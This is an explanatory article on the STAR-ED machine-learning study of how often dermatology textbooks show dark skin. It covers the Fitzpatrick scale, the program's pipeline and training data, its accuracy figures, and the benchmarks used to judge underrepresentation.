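# The STAR-ED study of skin tone in medical teaching images

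## What did the STAR-ED study set out to count, and why?

STAR-ED is a computer program that estimates what share of the skin pictures in a medical textbook show dark skin. Tadesse, Cintas and colleagues described it in *Skin Tone Analysis for Representation in Educational Materials (STAR-ED) using machine learning*, which appeared in the journal *npj Digital Medicine* on 18 August 2023, and tried it on four standard dermatology textbooks. They found that 10.5% of the skin pictures showed brown or black skin, though this figure depends on how well the program classifies skin tone.

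The STAR-ED paper has fifteen authors. The first author, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, was at IBM Research in Nairobi, and other IBM authors were in New York and Zurich. The rest came from Stanford, the University of Pennsylvania, Temple, the University of California San Francisco (UCSF) and Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center. The last author, Roxana Daneshjou, is a dermatologist and biomedical data scientist at Stanford. Roughly speaking, the computer scientists built the program to address a problem the dermatologists brought to them.

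Doctors recognise many skin diseases by sight, but the same disease can look quite different on light and dark skin. The team gave two examples in a blog post on the day the study was published, *Skin Tone Analysis for Representation in Educational Materials (STAR-ED)*. Psoriasis, a chronic disease that causes raised, scaly patches, is salmon-coloured on light skin but can be brown or purple on dark skin. Basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, is pink and pearly on light skin but can be pigmented and shiny on dark skin. A student who has seen these diseases only on light skin has learned descriptions that don't fit all patients.

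Conditions that turn light skin red or pink can be subtler or harder to see on dark skin, as the journalist Usha Lee McFarling reported for STAT News in *Lack of darker skin in textbooks and journals harms care* (2020). A verbal description is a poor substitute for a photograph of these differences. Jenna Lester, a UCSF dermatologist who later joined the STAR-ED team, remembers lecturers who described how a condition would look on dark skin but had no photograph of it, according to Prova Education's *Images of Darker Skin Are Absent from Medical Texts* (2022). The STAR-ED paper claims only that the missing photographs could contribute to missed diagnoses.

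### A sunburn scale put to another use

To count pictures of dark skin, the STAR-ED team had to define "dark". They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin into six types, from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). Dermatologists now widely use it as shorthand for skin colour, but Thomas Fitzpatrick of Harvard devised it in 1975 to choose the right dose of ultraviolet light for patients with white skin. Goon, Banfield and colleagues (2021), in *Skin cancers in skin types IV–VI*, trace it to a psoriasis treatment that combines ultraviolet light with a light-sensitising drug. Eye and skin colour proved misleading guides to the dose, so the scale classified people by how they react to the sun.

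The original method was a questionnaire in which people graded how red they were a day after their first unprotected sun exposure of early summer, and how tanned they were after a week. Del Bino, Duval and Bernerd (2018), in *Clinical and Biological Characterization of Skin Pigmentation Diversity*, explain that the method at first had only four types, all for white skin. Type V, for brown skin of Asian and Latin American origin, and type VI, for dark skin of African origin, came later. Doctors assigned those two types by colour or ancestry, regardless of the person's history of sunburn.

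| Fitzpatrick type | Reaction to sun, as the scale now describes it | Group in STAR-ED |
|---|---|---|
| I | Always burns, never tans | Light |
| II | Usually burns, tans minimally | Light |
| III | Occasionally burns, usually tans evenly | Light |
| IV | Rarely burns, always tans well | Light |
| V | Very rarely burns, tans very easily | Dark |
| VI | Never burns, always tans | Dark |

Goon and colleagues object that the last two descriptions are false, since people with dark skin do burn. The more serious problem for counting pictures is that a photograph doesn't show how a person's skin reacts to the sun. Whoever labels the picture judges the colour by eye, and people judge differently. Europeans may label people from many parts of Asia and North Africa as type V, while people who live there may regard the local population as mostly type III or IV. STAR-ED's two groups divide between types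 IV and V, so this disagreement can change which group a picture is counted in. Tadesse and colleagues accept that the scale is subjective and say that a later version could use another one.

The STAR-ED researchers drew the line between types IV and V because they wanted to reproduce the results of earlier studies, which had concentrated on types V and VI, the skin tones most neglected in teaching materials. That reason is sensible, but the split makes "light" a very broad category, ranging from skin that never tans to olive and light brown skin. Goon and colleagues put Chinese Singaporeans at types III to IV, so a textbook with hundreds of pictures of Chinese patients could get the same score as a textbook with none. Jean Bolognia, the Yale dermatologist who edits one of the four books, told McFarling in 2020 that it did not have enough images of Asian skin. If a new edition corrected this,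 STAR-ED's measure would not show the improvement.

The program uses a classifier to label skin as light or dark. A classifier learns from labelled examples to sort new items into categories, and this one was trained on thousands of photographs that already had Fitzpatrick types assigned.

### Seventeen years of counting by hand

The 10.5% figure came as little surprise in the field. As early as 2006, Ebede and Papier's *Disparities in dermatology educational resources* examined the main teaching resources in dermatology and called their coverage of dark skin "limited and variable". According to a later summary by the medical news site MDedge, only 2% of teaching events at the American Academy of Dermatology's annual meetings focused on skin of colour, and textbooks had little or nothing on how common conditions such as acne look on dark skin.

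Louie and Wilkes (2018) looked beyond dermatology in *Representations of race and skin tone in medical textbook imagery*. They coded race and skin tone separately in 4,146 images from four books on anatomy and physical examination that top medical schools assign. The racial mix was close to that of the US population: 62.5% of the people pictured were White, 20.4% Black and 17.0% other people of colour. But 74.5% of the images showed light skin, 21% medium and 4.5% dark. A publisher can therefore include a reasonable number of Black patients and still show very little dark skin.

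Early in 2020 doctors noticed that COVID-19 could cause rashes and changes in the skin of the toes, which prompted the next count. Lester searched the medical literature to see what these looked like on Black patients and found no pictures, McFarling reports. Lester and colleagues published the result that year in a paper on the absence of skin of colour from COVID-19 publications. In an interview in The Hospitalist's *How Kodak Gold contributed to bias in dermatology*, Lester suggested how such a gap could sustain itself. Many of the published photographs probably came from primary care, and a family doctor who has never seen a rash on dark skin may not recognise it, and so is unlikely to photograph it for others.

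STAR-ED grew out of *Skin color in dermatology textbooks* (2020), a short study by Adelekun, Onyekaba and Lipoff, three University of Pennsylvania researchers who later became STAR-ED authors. STAR-ED took its choice of textbooks from that study, and its program was meant to replace the study's hand count. The earlier study found that 4% to 18% of images showed dark skin, depending on the book, and that this share had changed little from textbooks published 15 years earlier.

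The uneven use of dark skin across diseases was arguably worse than the totals. McFarling reports that many of the books had no pictures of acne, psoriasis or dermatitis on dark skin, yet relied heavily on dark skin to illustrate syphilis. In a separate analysis, Lester had found darker skin in 28% of the pictures of infectious diseases, and about twice as often where the infection was sexually transmitted. Bolognia recalled from student days that the syphilis patients in the clinic were often fair-skinned while the ones in the pictures were not, and wondered whether photographers had gone to the people least likely to refuse.

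Two recent counts show little sign of improvement. Nagata, Ohde and Kottner (2026), in *Representation of different skin colors in German nursing textbooks*, found 475 relevant images in the current editions of ten textbooks. They used the Monk scale, a newer set of ten skin tones designed to describe colour directly, and treated the first four tones as light, the next three as medium and the last three as dark. Light skin appeared in 92.6% of the images, medium skin in 7.4% and dark skin in none. Of 48 signs and diseases, 34 appeared on light skin only. The books cover early pressure sores and cyanosis (a bluish tinge from lack of oxygen), which nurses are often well placed to catch first.

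The other count, in rheumatology, is *Analysis of the representation of skin tone diversity amongst medical resources* (Kihumba, Dixon and colleagues, 2025). It covered 790 images of the skin signs of three autoimmune diseases, taken from the textbooks and online resources of a British hospital library. The median skin tone was between 1 and 2 on the ten-point Monk scale, with no significant change between 2009 and 2022. One person scored every image, which is a weakness, but scoring errors are unlikely to explain such a lopsided result. The images also stop in 2022, so they cannot show whether publishers have changed their practice since STAR-ED appeared.

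These percentages do not form a trend, because the studies looked at different books and classified skin tone differently. Louie and Wilkes used three broad tones, the dermatologists used Fitzpatrick types and the two recent teams used Monk tones, so "dark" covers a different range of people in each. But the counts all point in the same direction, and it is very unlikely that labelling errors made all of them wrong in the same way.

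### The case for a program

People had already counted by hand and got roughly the same answer, so the main reason to build a machine was speed. Someone counting by hand has to find every picture in a book that may run to thousands of pages, discard the diagrams and microscope slides, and judge the skin in the rest. Tadesse and colleagues report that labelling the textbooks for the earlier study took more than 100 person-hours, while STAR-ED produces its assessment in minutes. Other researchers had already used software to estimate skin tone in tidy research collections of skin photographs, but they say nobody had done it for teaching materials, where the pictures sit among text, tables and drawings.

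The comparison slightly overstates the time saved, because it leaves out the work of building and checking the program. People had to label the training photographs, and trained labellers then went through the pictures in all four textbooks to check the program's results. The program starts to save time when it is used on other material. There are many more textbooks, lecture slides and journal articles to check, and no dermatology department is going to spend 100 hours on each.

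The second argument for automation is consistency. People who label hundreds of pictures get tired, disagree with each other and sometimes disagree with their own earlier answers. A program can remove the random part of this error, but it learns from labels that people assigned, so it keeps the errors they share. If the labellers tend to call a certain shade of brown type IV, the program will probably do so too.

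Some researchers still count images by hand. Studies by Nagata and colleagues and by Kihumba and colleagues, both published more than two years after STAR-ED, relied on people to judge the images. Kihumba's team mentioned artificial intelligence only as something future work might consider.

Daneshjou presented the study as a reversal of the usual story, in which an AI system turns out to be biased. "In this case we've trained an AI model that detects human bias," Daneshjou said in Stanford HAI's *AI Shows Dermatology Educational Materials Often Lack Darker Skin Tones* (2023), an article from the university's institute for human-centred AI. (The article misnames the scale "Fitzgerald" and implies that the one-in-ten figure covers lecture notes, slides and journal articles as well. It comes from the four textbooks.)

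The program measures the share of images that show dark skin. Saying it "detects human bias" is a bit generous, because that share has several possible causes. William James, lead author of another major dermatology textbook, told McFarling that publishers limit the number of photographs and that redness is hard to show on dark skin. Kihumba and colleagues suspect that editors assume light skin shows disease more clearly, and note that the textbooks in their sample came from Britain and the United States, where most people are white. Some of this is prejudice and some of it is habit or supply. Counting images can't distinguish between these causes, which a publisher would need to do to fix the problem.

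Still, a publisher could learn that there is a problem before the book goes to print. Daneshjou envisions authors and editors running a manuscript through STAR-ED while they can still add pictures. In its blog post, the team also imagines professional societies and licensing boards setting a minimum share of dark-skin images for publishers to meet.

The authors do not say what the minimum should be, and it is not obvious. Louie and Wilkes compared their books with the US population. Kihumba and colleagues tested for equal numbers in all ten Monk tones, a test that the populations of Britain and the United States would fail. According to the blog post, far more people in the world have dark skin than light, but that is doubtful under the study's own split, which counts much of East Asia's population as light-skinned. A minimum for the book as a whole would also let a publisher comply by adding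 more dark skin to the chapter on syphilis and other sexually transmitted infections, while still showing psoriasis only as the salmon colour it has on light skin.

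## How does the program get from a textbook file to a skin-tone count?

The team built the program twice. A prototype for a 2021 workshop measured skin colour with a formula, and the version published in 2023 used a trained classifier instead. The prototype's errors help explain several of the changes.

### The 2021 prototype

*Automated Evaluation of Representation in Dermatology Educational Materials* (Tadesse, Kim and colleagues, 2020) described a program that extracted the pictures from a textbook's PDF file. People then removed the charts, diagrams and other pictures that showed no skin. Next, a neural network (a program that learns from examples by adjusting many internal weights) marked the diseased skin in each picture so that the program could measure only the healthy skin around it. Diseased skin, such as a purple patch of psoriasis, can differ in colour from the rest of a person's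 skin.

The colour measurement was the individual typology angle, or ITA. To calculate it, the program converted the healthy pixels to a colour system called CIELAB, which describes a colour with three numbers. L is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white, a runs from green to red, and b runs from blue to yellow. The angle uses the averages of L and b, after the program drops outlying pixels:

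ITA = arctan((L − 50) / b) × 180/π

The arctangent turns the ratio into an angle, and the last term converts it to degrees. Lighter skin gives a larger angle. Kinyanjui, Odonga and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Skin Tone and Effects on Classification Performance in Dermatology Datasets*, had used the same method on research collections. They chose the angle because it tracks the amount of pigment in the skin and a computer can calculate it from any image. They sorted the angles into bands named after colours, and the prototype matched these bands to Fitzpatrick types.

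| ITA | Kinyanjui's band | Type in the prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Above 41° | Light or very light | I |
| 34.5° to 41° | Intermediate, lighter half | II |
| 28° to 34.5° | Intermediate, darker half | III |
| 19° to 28° | Tanned, lighter half | IV |
| 10° to 19° | Tanned, darker half | V |
| 10° or below | Dark | VI |

Suppose a patch of skin has L = 60 and b = 18. Then (60 − 50)/18 is about 0.56, the angle is 29°, and the skin is type III. A photograph of the same skin in a slightly dimmer room might have L = 55 and the same b. The angle would then be 15.5°, which is type V, so the picture would move from the light group to the dark group even though the patient is the same. In this range, each point of lightness changes the angle by almost 3°, so a change of between three and four points is enough to cross the whole of type IV.

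This happens with real photographs. *Revisiting Skin Tone Fairness in Dermatological Lesion Classification* (Kalb, Kushibar and colleagues, 2023) compared published ways of calculating the angle on 10,015 close-up images of skin lesions. One method classified as type I every image that another had classified as type V or VI. Two of the more careful methods agreed that the skin was type IV or darker in only eight images. Those photographs were dark, but a dermatologist who looked at them thought the skin was probably type III or lighter. Celia Cintas of IBM Research in Nairobi co-wrote this paper and both versions of the program, so the team knew the problem well.

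The bands are also debatable. In *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology*, Groh, Harris and colleagues fitted their own bands to a large set of labelled photographs, and those bands put 15.5° in type III. Even then, the type calculated from the angle differed from the human label by more than one type in about 30% of pictures. The formula also leaves out *a*, the green-to-red number. In *Skin Tone in the Wild*, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) attribute systematic errors to this omission.

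The angle works better in controlled conditions. *Skin Color Measurement from Dermatoscopic Images* (2025) tested it on computer-generated images with a known amount of pigment. It stayed reliable under different lighting as long as the software first separated out the healthy skin correctly. The prototype performed worst at that step.

The team tested the prototype on three textbooks, using the labels from the earlier hand count by Adelekun and colleagues as the standard.

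| Textbook | Dark skin, prototype | Dark skin, hand labels |
|---|---|---|
| Bolognia's *Dermatology* | 17.42% | 11.92% |
| *Fitzpatrick's Color Atlas* | 6.82% | 9.56% |
| *Fitzpatrick's Dermatology* | 7.84% | 11.78% |

The paper's headline figure of 10.7% dark skin is the plain average of the prototype's three estimates. It is close to the hand labels' average of 11.1% because errors for individual books cancelled out. The prototype overstated the share in one book by almost half and understated it in another by a third. It also made Bolognia look more than twice as diverse as *Fitzpatrick's Dermatology*, when the hand labels put the two books level.

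Tadesse and colleagues attributed much of the error to masking. On dark skin, the network tended to mark the whole picture as diseased, which left no healthy skin to measure. They blamed this partly on having too few training pictures of dark skin.

### One page through the 2023 version

A textbook page might contain two columns of text, a small table, a photograph of psoriasis on an elbow and a microscope image of the same disease. The 2023 program should count the elbow once, as light or dark skin, and ignore the rest. It does this in four steps.

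The program first has to find the pictures in the textbook file. A PDF is mostly a list of printing instructions and doesn't necessarily label its photographs. Both versions of the program therefore start with IBM's Corpus Conversion Service (Staar, Dolfi and colleagues, 2018). Older converters relied on hand-written rules about page layout. IBM's service uses models trained on pages where people had marked the titles, tables, figures and other elements, so it can handle a new layout without new rules. It records each picture's page number and coordinates. STAR-ED uses these to cut out each picture, and discards any less than 100 pixels wide or high.

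The program next picks out the pictures that show skin, a job previously done by hand. It first reduces each picture to 38 numbers. Thirty-two of them describe edges. At every pixel, the program compares the brightness of the neighbours to the left and right, and of those above and below, to find the direction and strength of any change. It then adds up the changes in 32 bins by direction, giving more weight to strong edges. The other six numbers are the average and the spread of L, a and b across the picture.

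A line drawing and a close-up of an elbow should differ a lot on these measures. The microscope image is probably harder to tell from skin, since stained tissue can be just as pink. When Tadesse and colleagues plotted skin and non-skin pictures using a summary of the 38 numbers, the two groups overlapped heavily, so a simple cut-off would not have worked. They used XGBoost, which builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before. It did slightly better than the main alternative they tried. They saw no need for a neural network because XGBoost worked well enough.

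**Masking the background.** The elbow photograph may also include a sleeve or a ruler, which the program removes by colour. It keeps pixels whose values fall within ranges typical of skin, then grows regions outwards from them and tidies up the edges. The team took its colour ranges from earlier research. Groh and colleagues used a similar rule, in which a skin pixel's red value must be above 95 out of 255 and must exceed its green value by more than 15.

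This method is cruder than the prototype's neural network. The authors chose it because the network approach had been shown to work on standardised close-ups, which textbook photographs are not, and because a program with simple colour rules needs less computing power. The rules also need no training pictures, the shortage of which had hurt the prototype. They can still fail on dark skin if the people who chose the ranges had mostly light skin in mind. For example, a minimum red value like the one above could exclude very dark or shadowed skin.

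The main drawback is that the program no longer separates diseased skin from healthy skin, so the colour of the psoriasis can influence the result. Tadesse and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and plan to add a step that removes the diseased areas. They argue that the colour rules are good enough to choose between two broad groups.

ResNet-18, a neural network with 18 layers and about 11.7 million adjustable weights, then classifies the skin tone in what remains of the elbow. It had already learned to recognise objects in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million ordinary photographs. A network that can already pick out edges, textures and colours needs far fewer skin pictures than one that starts from nothing. The team replaced the last layer with one that has two outputs, light and dark, and retrained the network on Fitzpatrick17k for 20 epochs, or passes through the training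 pictures.

The training set was lopsided, with 13,844 pictures of light skin and 2,168 of dark skin. A network that labeled every picture "light" would be right 86% of the time but would never identify dark skin. Classifiers are usually trained to minimize a loss, which for each picture is −log(p), where p is the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. The team multiplied this loss by a weight that was larger for the rarer group. If the weights exactly offset the imbalance, a mistake on a picture of dark skin would add about 6.4 times as much loss as an equally confident mistake on one of light skin.

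The team dropped the angle because it is sensitive to lighting. A network can learn from thousands of examples to label light skin as "light" even in a dim photograph, but the formula cannot adjust for lighting. On DermEducation, the angle scored 0.36 and the network 0.91, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Masking may reduce this advantage, because the background can show how the scene was lit. A white sheet that looks grey suggests a dim photograph, but masking removes the sheet before the image reaches STAR-ED's network. Matias and colleagues give their newer network the whole picture for this reason, and it handled uncontrolled photographs much better than earlier methods did. Their pictures were of faces, so the result may not apply to close-ups of other body parts, such as elbows.

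Finally, the program divides the number of dark pictures by the number of skin pictures, and that is the book's score.

### The pictures it learned from

Each step had different training and test data, which is probably why descriptions of the study so often get them wrong.

| Step | Trained on | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Finding pictures | Pages annotated for IBM's service, before the study | No separate test in the study |
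| Keeping skin | DermEducation | DermEducation; the four textbooks |
| Masking | Nothing, since the colour ranges are fixed | 22 Wikimedia photographs that a dermatologist masked by hand |
| Judging tone | ImageNet, then Fitzpatrick17k | Held-back parts of Fitzpatrick17k; DermEducation; the four textbooks |

The team used the four medical textbooks only to test STAR-ED, not to train it. Stanford HAI mistakenly reported that textbook images were among the training data. The mistake is understandable, since the team's own blog post, *Skin Tone Analysis for Representation in Educational Materials (STAR-ED)*, and Cintas (2025), *Towards fairness in machine learning for dermatology*, also call the textbook labels training data. The difference matters because a program trained on these four books would be expected to do well on them, so a publisher could learn little from its score about how it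 would do on another book.

DermEducation is a set of 2,708 pictures that dermatologists use to study for board exams. Of these, 461 show no skin, 1,932 show light skin and 315 show dark skin. A medical student labelled them and a dermatologist checked the labels.

Fitzpatrick17k is larger and messier. Groh and colleagues assembled it from two free online atlases of skin disease, with 12,672 pictures from DermaAmin and 3,905 from Atlas Dermatologico, covering 114 conditions. Annotators at Scale AI, a data-labelling company, did most of the skin-type labelling, as *SkinCon* (2023) confirms, although Tadesse and colleagues write that dermatologists generated the labels. Between two and five annotators judged each picture. A dermatologist labelled only 312 pictures, to check the annotators' work. The annotators chose exactly the same type as the dermatologist for 26% of the type IV pictures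 and 34% of the type V ones. They were usually within one type, but a difference of one type can move a picture across STAR-ED's line between light and dark.

The annotators could not assign a skin type to 565 of the 16,577 pictures in Fitzpatrick17k. Removing those leaves 16,012, exactly the number STAR-ED used, so the team seems to have removed only the unlabelled pictures. The set has other problems. Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh (2024), in *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets*, found plants, animals and X-rays in it, along with many duplicates. Of 1,425 pairs of almost identical pictures, 803 had different skin-type labels, and in the worst cases one copy was labelled type I and the other type V. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) used their list to remove duplicates, which left 11,394 pictures.

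Contradictory labels make it harder for a network to learn the boundary between skin-tone categories. Duplicates can also inflate its test scores if one copy of a picture is in the training set and the other is in the test set. The scores on textbooks and DermEducation are therefore more informative than those on Fitzpatrick17k.

### What an outsider can run

The team describes STAR-ED as open source, and IBM put code on the software-sharing site GitHub. A public copy of IBM's *star-ed* repository has a licence but only one upload and no packaged release, so it looks more like code to accompany a paper than a product for editors.

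Stanford HAI also said the dataset was available. In Medical Xpress's republished version of the article, *AI uncovers bias in dermatology training tools* (2023), the link leads to Fitzpatrick17k, which was already public. DermEducation remains private, though the authors offer it on request. The textbooks were the authors' own copies of commercial books, so anyone repeating the test has to obtain them and label the pictures again.

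The bigger obstacle for a publisher is the first step, which relies on the Corpus Conversion Service. This is a cloud platform that ran on IBM's internal systems when Staar and colleagues described it in 2018. The rest of the program needs it, or something like it, to supply the pictures.

A plausible substitute is now available. *Docling* (Livathinos, Auer and colleagues, 2025) describes a free document converter released in July 2024 by an IBM group that includes Peter Staar, one of the STAR-ED authors. It can extract figures and runs on an ordinary computer, so it should suit a publisher that does not want to upload an unpublished manuscript. In the group's tests, it took an average of 3.1 seconds a page on a standard processor and about half a second with a graphics chip. At those speeds, a 3,000-page textbook would take roughly two and a half hours on the processor or 24 minutes with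 the graphics chip. Somebody would still have to connect the converter to the STAR-ED code and check that it finds the same pictures.

Searches of the medical and computer science literature found no report of a publisher using STAR-ED, though one could have tried it privately. The team announced plans for a pilot with publishers in its 2023 paper, and in February 2025 Cintas still described publishers' use of STAR-ED as something the team envisioned.

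Researchers do not seem to have adopted STAR-ED widely either, though they would be more likely to report using it. For *Skin Tone Representation of Early Lyme Disease in Medical Education Resources*, two people coded every picture by eye. *Skin color representation in orthopedic literature* used a different AI classifier, which assigned each picture to one of the six Fitzpatrick types, something the published version of STAR-ED cannot do.

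## What did the study find, and how accurate are its figures?

People labelled 6,165 pictures from the four textbooks and found dark skin in 626 of them, or 10.2%. Tadesse and colleagues used these labels to judge the program's estimates, so the labels are the better guide to what the books contain.

| Textbook | Chapters used | Labelled skin pictures | Dark skin | Share dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
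| *Rook's Textbook of Dermatology* | 3 | 340 | 21 | 6.2% |
| Bolognia's *Dermatology* | 160 | 3,164 | 311 | 9.8% |
| *Fitzpatrick's Color Atlas* | 36 | 820 | 73 | 8.9% |
| *Fitzpatrick's Dermatology* | 217 | 1,841 | 221 | 12.0% |

The counts do not quite match the paper's headline figure. The abstract says 10.5% of all the skin pictures show dark skin, but the results section gives 10.5% as the highest share in any one book. By the hand labels, the share is 10.2% overall and 12.0% in *Fitzpatrick's Dermatology*. The authors do not explain the difference, which is too small to change the finding that about one picture in ten shows dark skin.

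Rook's has the lowest share, but the team used only three of its chapters. Twenty-one pictures of dark skin are too few to rank a whole textbook, especially when some diseases appear on dark skin much more often than others.

The hand labels contain errors too. Non-dermatologists assigned them after training on examples, and the team compared a subset with experts' labels. The two sets agreed on 85.5% of the pictures from Bolognia, 86.0% from the *Color Atlas* and 88.7% from *Fitzpatrick's Dermatology*. Much of this agreement could arise by chance. If two people each labelled a random tenth of the pictures "dark", they would still agree on 82% of them, because both would call most pictures light. The overall split between light and dark was similar in both sets of labels, so many of the disagreements probably cancelled out. But in the labels that the team used to test its 2021 prototype,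 11.9% of Bolognia's pictures were dark, two percentage points more than in the new labels.

### The scores for each step

The study reports several measures of accuracy. For the skin-tone step, *recall* is the share of dark pictures that the program labels dark, and *precision* is the share of the pictures it labels dark that really are. The F1 score combines the two and is high only when both are high:

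F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the program ranks pictures. It is the probability that the program rates a randomly chosen picture of dark skin as more likely to show dark skin than a randomly chosen picture of light skin. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Step | Tested on | AUROC | F1 |
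|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping skin pictures | DermEducation | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Keeping skin pictures | Four textbooks | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Judging tone | Fitzpatrick17k | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Judging tone | DermEducation | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Judging tone | Four textbooks | Shown only in a chart | Shown only in a chart |

The skin-tone scores of 0.87 and 0.91 in the abstract match the cross-validation on Fitzpatrick17k, although the abstract gives them just after mentioning the test on four textbooks. For the cross-validation, the researchers divided the collection into five parts, trained the program on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every part.

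Most pictures in the four textbooks show skin, so a program that kept every picture would average an F1 score of 0.85, not far below STAR-ED's 0.90. The AUROC of 0.96 is better evidence that this step works, since keeping every picture would score only 0.5.

For skin tone, the team averaged the F1 scores of the two groups, weighting each by the group's size, so light skin accounts for 86% of the weight. On Fitzpatrick17k, a program that always answered "light" would score 0.80 and be right 86.5% of the time, compared with 0.91 and 90% for STAR-ED.

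The improvement is clearer in recall than in accuracy. A random forest, a simpler method that combines many decision trees, had an accuracy of 88% and a recall of 0.61, while STAR-ED's network had an accuracy of 90% and a recall of 0.88. Tadesse and colleagues do not say whether the 0.88 covers dark skin alone or averages the two groups. If it covers dark skin alone, the accuracy of 90% implies that the network was also right on about 90% of light pictures. If it is an average, the network was right on about 85% of dark pictures and 91% of light ones. In either case, only about 59% of the pictures it labelled dark were dark.

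Masking, which removes the background, had the weakest test. A dermatologist outlined the healthy skin in 22 photographs, and the team compared the program's masks with these outlines. The paper lists a true positive rate of 0.36, which would normally mean that the program found only 36% of the healthy skin. But the paper's four "rates" add up to about 1, so they must be shares of all the pixels. On that reading, the program kept a respectable 88% of the healthy skin, but 40% of the pixels it kept were something else. Some of these were diseased skin, which the dermatologist excluded and the program does not try to remove.

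Duplicate pictures may have inflated the scores on Fitzpatrick17k. *CleanPatrick* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2025) used 933 medical crowd workers to check the collection and identified 21% near-duplicates. It also found 32% label errors, but in the diagnoses, not the skin tones. When researchers split a collection into five parts at random, the copy of a test picture has a four-in-five chance of being in the training parts. Matias and colleagues describe a similar problem in collections of faces, where a network can memorise a person's features or the background of a photo session.

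Nobody seems to have measured how much the duplicates affected STAR-ED. Abhishek and colleagues removed them and trained a network to name the disease in each picture. Its accuracy was 4.7% on a set of dermatologist-checked pictures, compared with 26.7% in the original Fitzpatrick17k results, and 24.1% on a random sample, compared with 20.2%. They warn that the old and new figures are not directly comparable. STAR-ED scored just as well on DermEducation, a separate collection, which is the best sign that the duplicates did it little harm.

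### How the program can overcount dark skin

A program can classify most pictures correctly and still badly misestimate the share that show dark skin. Suppose a textbook has 1,000 skin pictures, of which 100 show dark skin, and the program classifies 88% of the dark pictures and 90% of the light ones correctly. It labels 88 of the dark pictures "dark", but it also gives that label to 90 of the 900 light ones. That makes 178 pictures labeled "dark", so the program's estimate is 17.8% instead of 10%.

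The overcount arises because there are nine times as many light-skin images that can be misclassified as dark. With the same error rates, a book with no dark-skin images would be measured as having 10%.

Anyone who knows the error rates can correct the result. If the false-alarm rate is the share of light pictures that the program labels dark, and recall is for dark skin alone, then:

true share = (reported share − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

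In the example, this gives (0.178 − 0.10) / (0.88 − 0.10) = 10%, which is correct. But the error rates may vary from book to book. If the program mislabels only 8% of the light pictures in another book with 10% dark skin, it will report 16%. An editor who still assumes a false-alarm rate of 10% will then calculate 7.7% instead of 10%.

A simpler remedy is for a person to check the pictures that the program labels dark. In the example, an editor would check 178 pictures instead of 1,000. Discarding the 90 light ones would leave 88, or 8.8%, which is much closer to the true figure.

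STAR-ED's estimates for the four textbooks do not seem to have been as far off as the 17.8% in the example, since Tadesse and colleagues describe its predictions as close to the hand labels. The program must therefore have made different errors on the textbooks. In a book with 10% dark skin, a program that misses 12% of the dark pictures will get the total right only if it mislabels about 1.3% of the light ones. The total could also be right if the program missed more dark pictures and mislabeled more light ones. Tadesse and colleagues do not give separate counts of the two kinds of error for the textbooks, so a publisher cannot tell whether they would also cancel out in a new manuscript. They did not cancel out for the 2021 prototype, which overstated dark skin in Bolognia by almost half.

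In *Behind the Paper*, the team wrote that STAR-ED "accurately reports the distribution of skin types" in a textbook. That may be true of these four books, but the published scores do not show that it is true of others.

A more recent count had a similar problem. *Skin color representation in orthopedic literature* (November 2026) used GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model that can interpret images, to classify figures from 14 open-access journals. Of the 2,025 figures that showed skin, GPT-4o classified 4.8% as showing dark skin. The researchers asked a dermatologist to label a sample of 129 figures. GPT-4o labelled six of these dark (4.7%) and the dermatologist labelled four (3.1%), a large overcount in relative terms but a difference of only two figures.

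GPT-4o and the dermatologist agreed poorly on the skin tone of individual figures. The researchers sorted skin into light, medium and dark, and GPT-4o matched the dermatologist 67.4% of the time. Most of the sample was light, so much of that agreement could have come by chance. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance, was 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In a larger check, a researcher reviewed figures that GPT-4o had marked as showing skin and judged that about a third showed none.

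The researchers argue that the overcount makes their conclusion safer, because the true share of dark skin is probably lower than 4.8%. This is reasonable for showing that dark skin is scarce, but less helpful to a journal that wants to track its progress. When GPT-4o classified 200 of the figures a second time, the share of dark skin fell from 6% to 5%.

### Underrepresented compared with whom?

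Tadesse and colleagues call dark skin underrepresented in the textbooks but do not compare the books with any population. The orthopaedic audit uses two comparisons, and the 10.2% figure looks very different in each.

One benchmark is the adult population of the United States, of whom 12.6% had dark skin. This figure comes from a national health survey of 2003–2004, in which dermatologists graded standardised photographs of 2,691 people aged 20 to 59. The share of images showing dark skin is about a fifth lower than this in the four textbooks together, but nearly the same in *Fitzpatrick's Dermatology*, at 12.0%.

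The other comparison is with 3,386 adults recruited to be ethnically diverse. Of these, 44% had dark skin, more than four times the share in the textbooks. The orthopaedic researchers used this group to approximate the world's population because no representative global survey of Fitzpatrick types exists.

Both benchmarks have problems. The US survey is more than 20 years old, and the country has become more diverse since. People in the diverse group reported their own skin type based on how they react to the sun, and such reports tend to overstate how dark skin is. For example, 17.8% of white respondents place themselves in type V or VI. But when the orthopaedic researchers adjusted the diverse group to match the populations of the world's regions, the share of people with dark skin rose to 52%. Orthopaedic journals, at 4.8%, are well below all of these figures. For the dermatology textbooks,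 the size of the gap depends almost entirely on which population they are compared with.

A textbook does not have to match the population's mix of skin tones to teach well. Students need to see each disease on different skin tones, and a book's overall share of darker skin is a poor measure of that. In *Assessment of Skin Phenotype Representation in a Popular Medical Licensing Educational Resource*, Cerdeña, Jaswaney and colleagues (2021) studied 1,251 images of skin from a bank of practice questions that many US medical students use before a licensing exam. Light skin outnumbered medium and dark skin by 12 to 1. Dermatology had the largest share of darker skin of any subject, at 17.8%, but no image in the bank showed a skin cancer on darker skin.

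This seems a better argument for more pictures than any comparison with a census. It would also justify showing some diseases on dark skin more often than in proportion to the population. If a book has only five pictures of a disease, a 12.6% target works out to less than one on dark skin.

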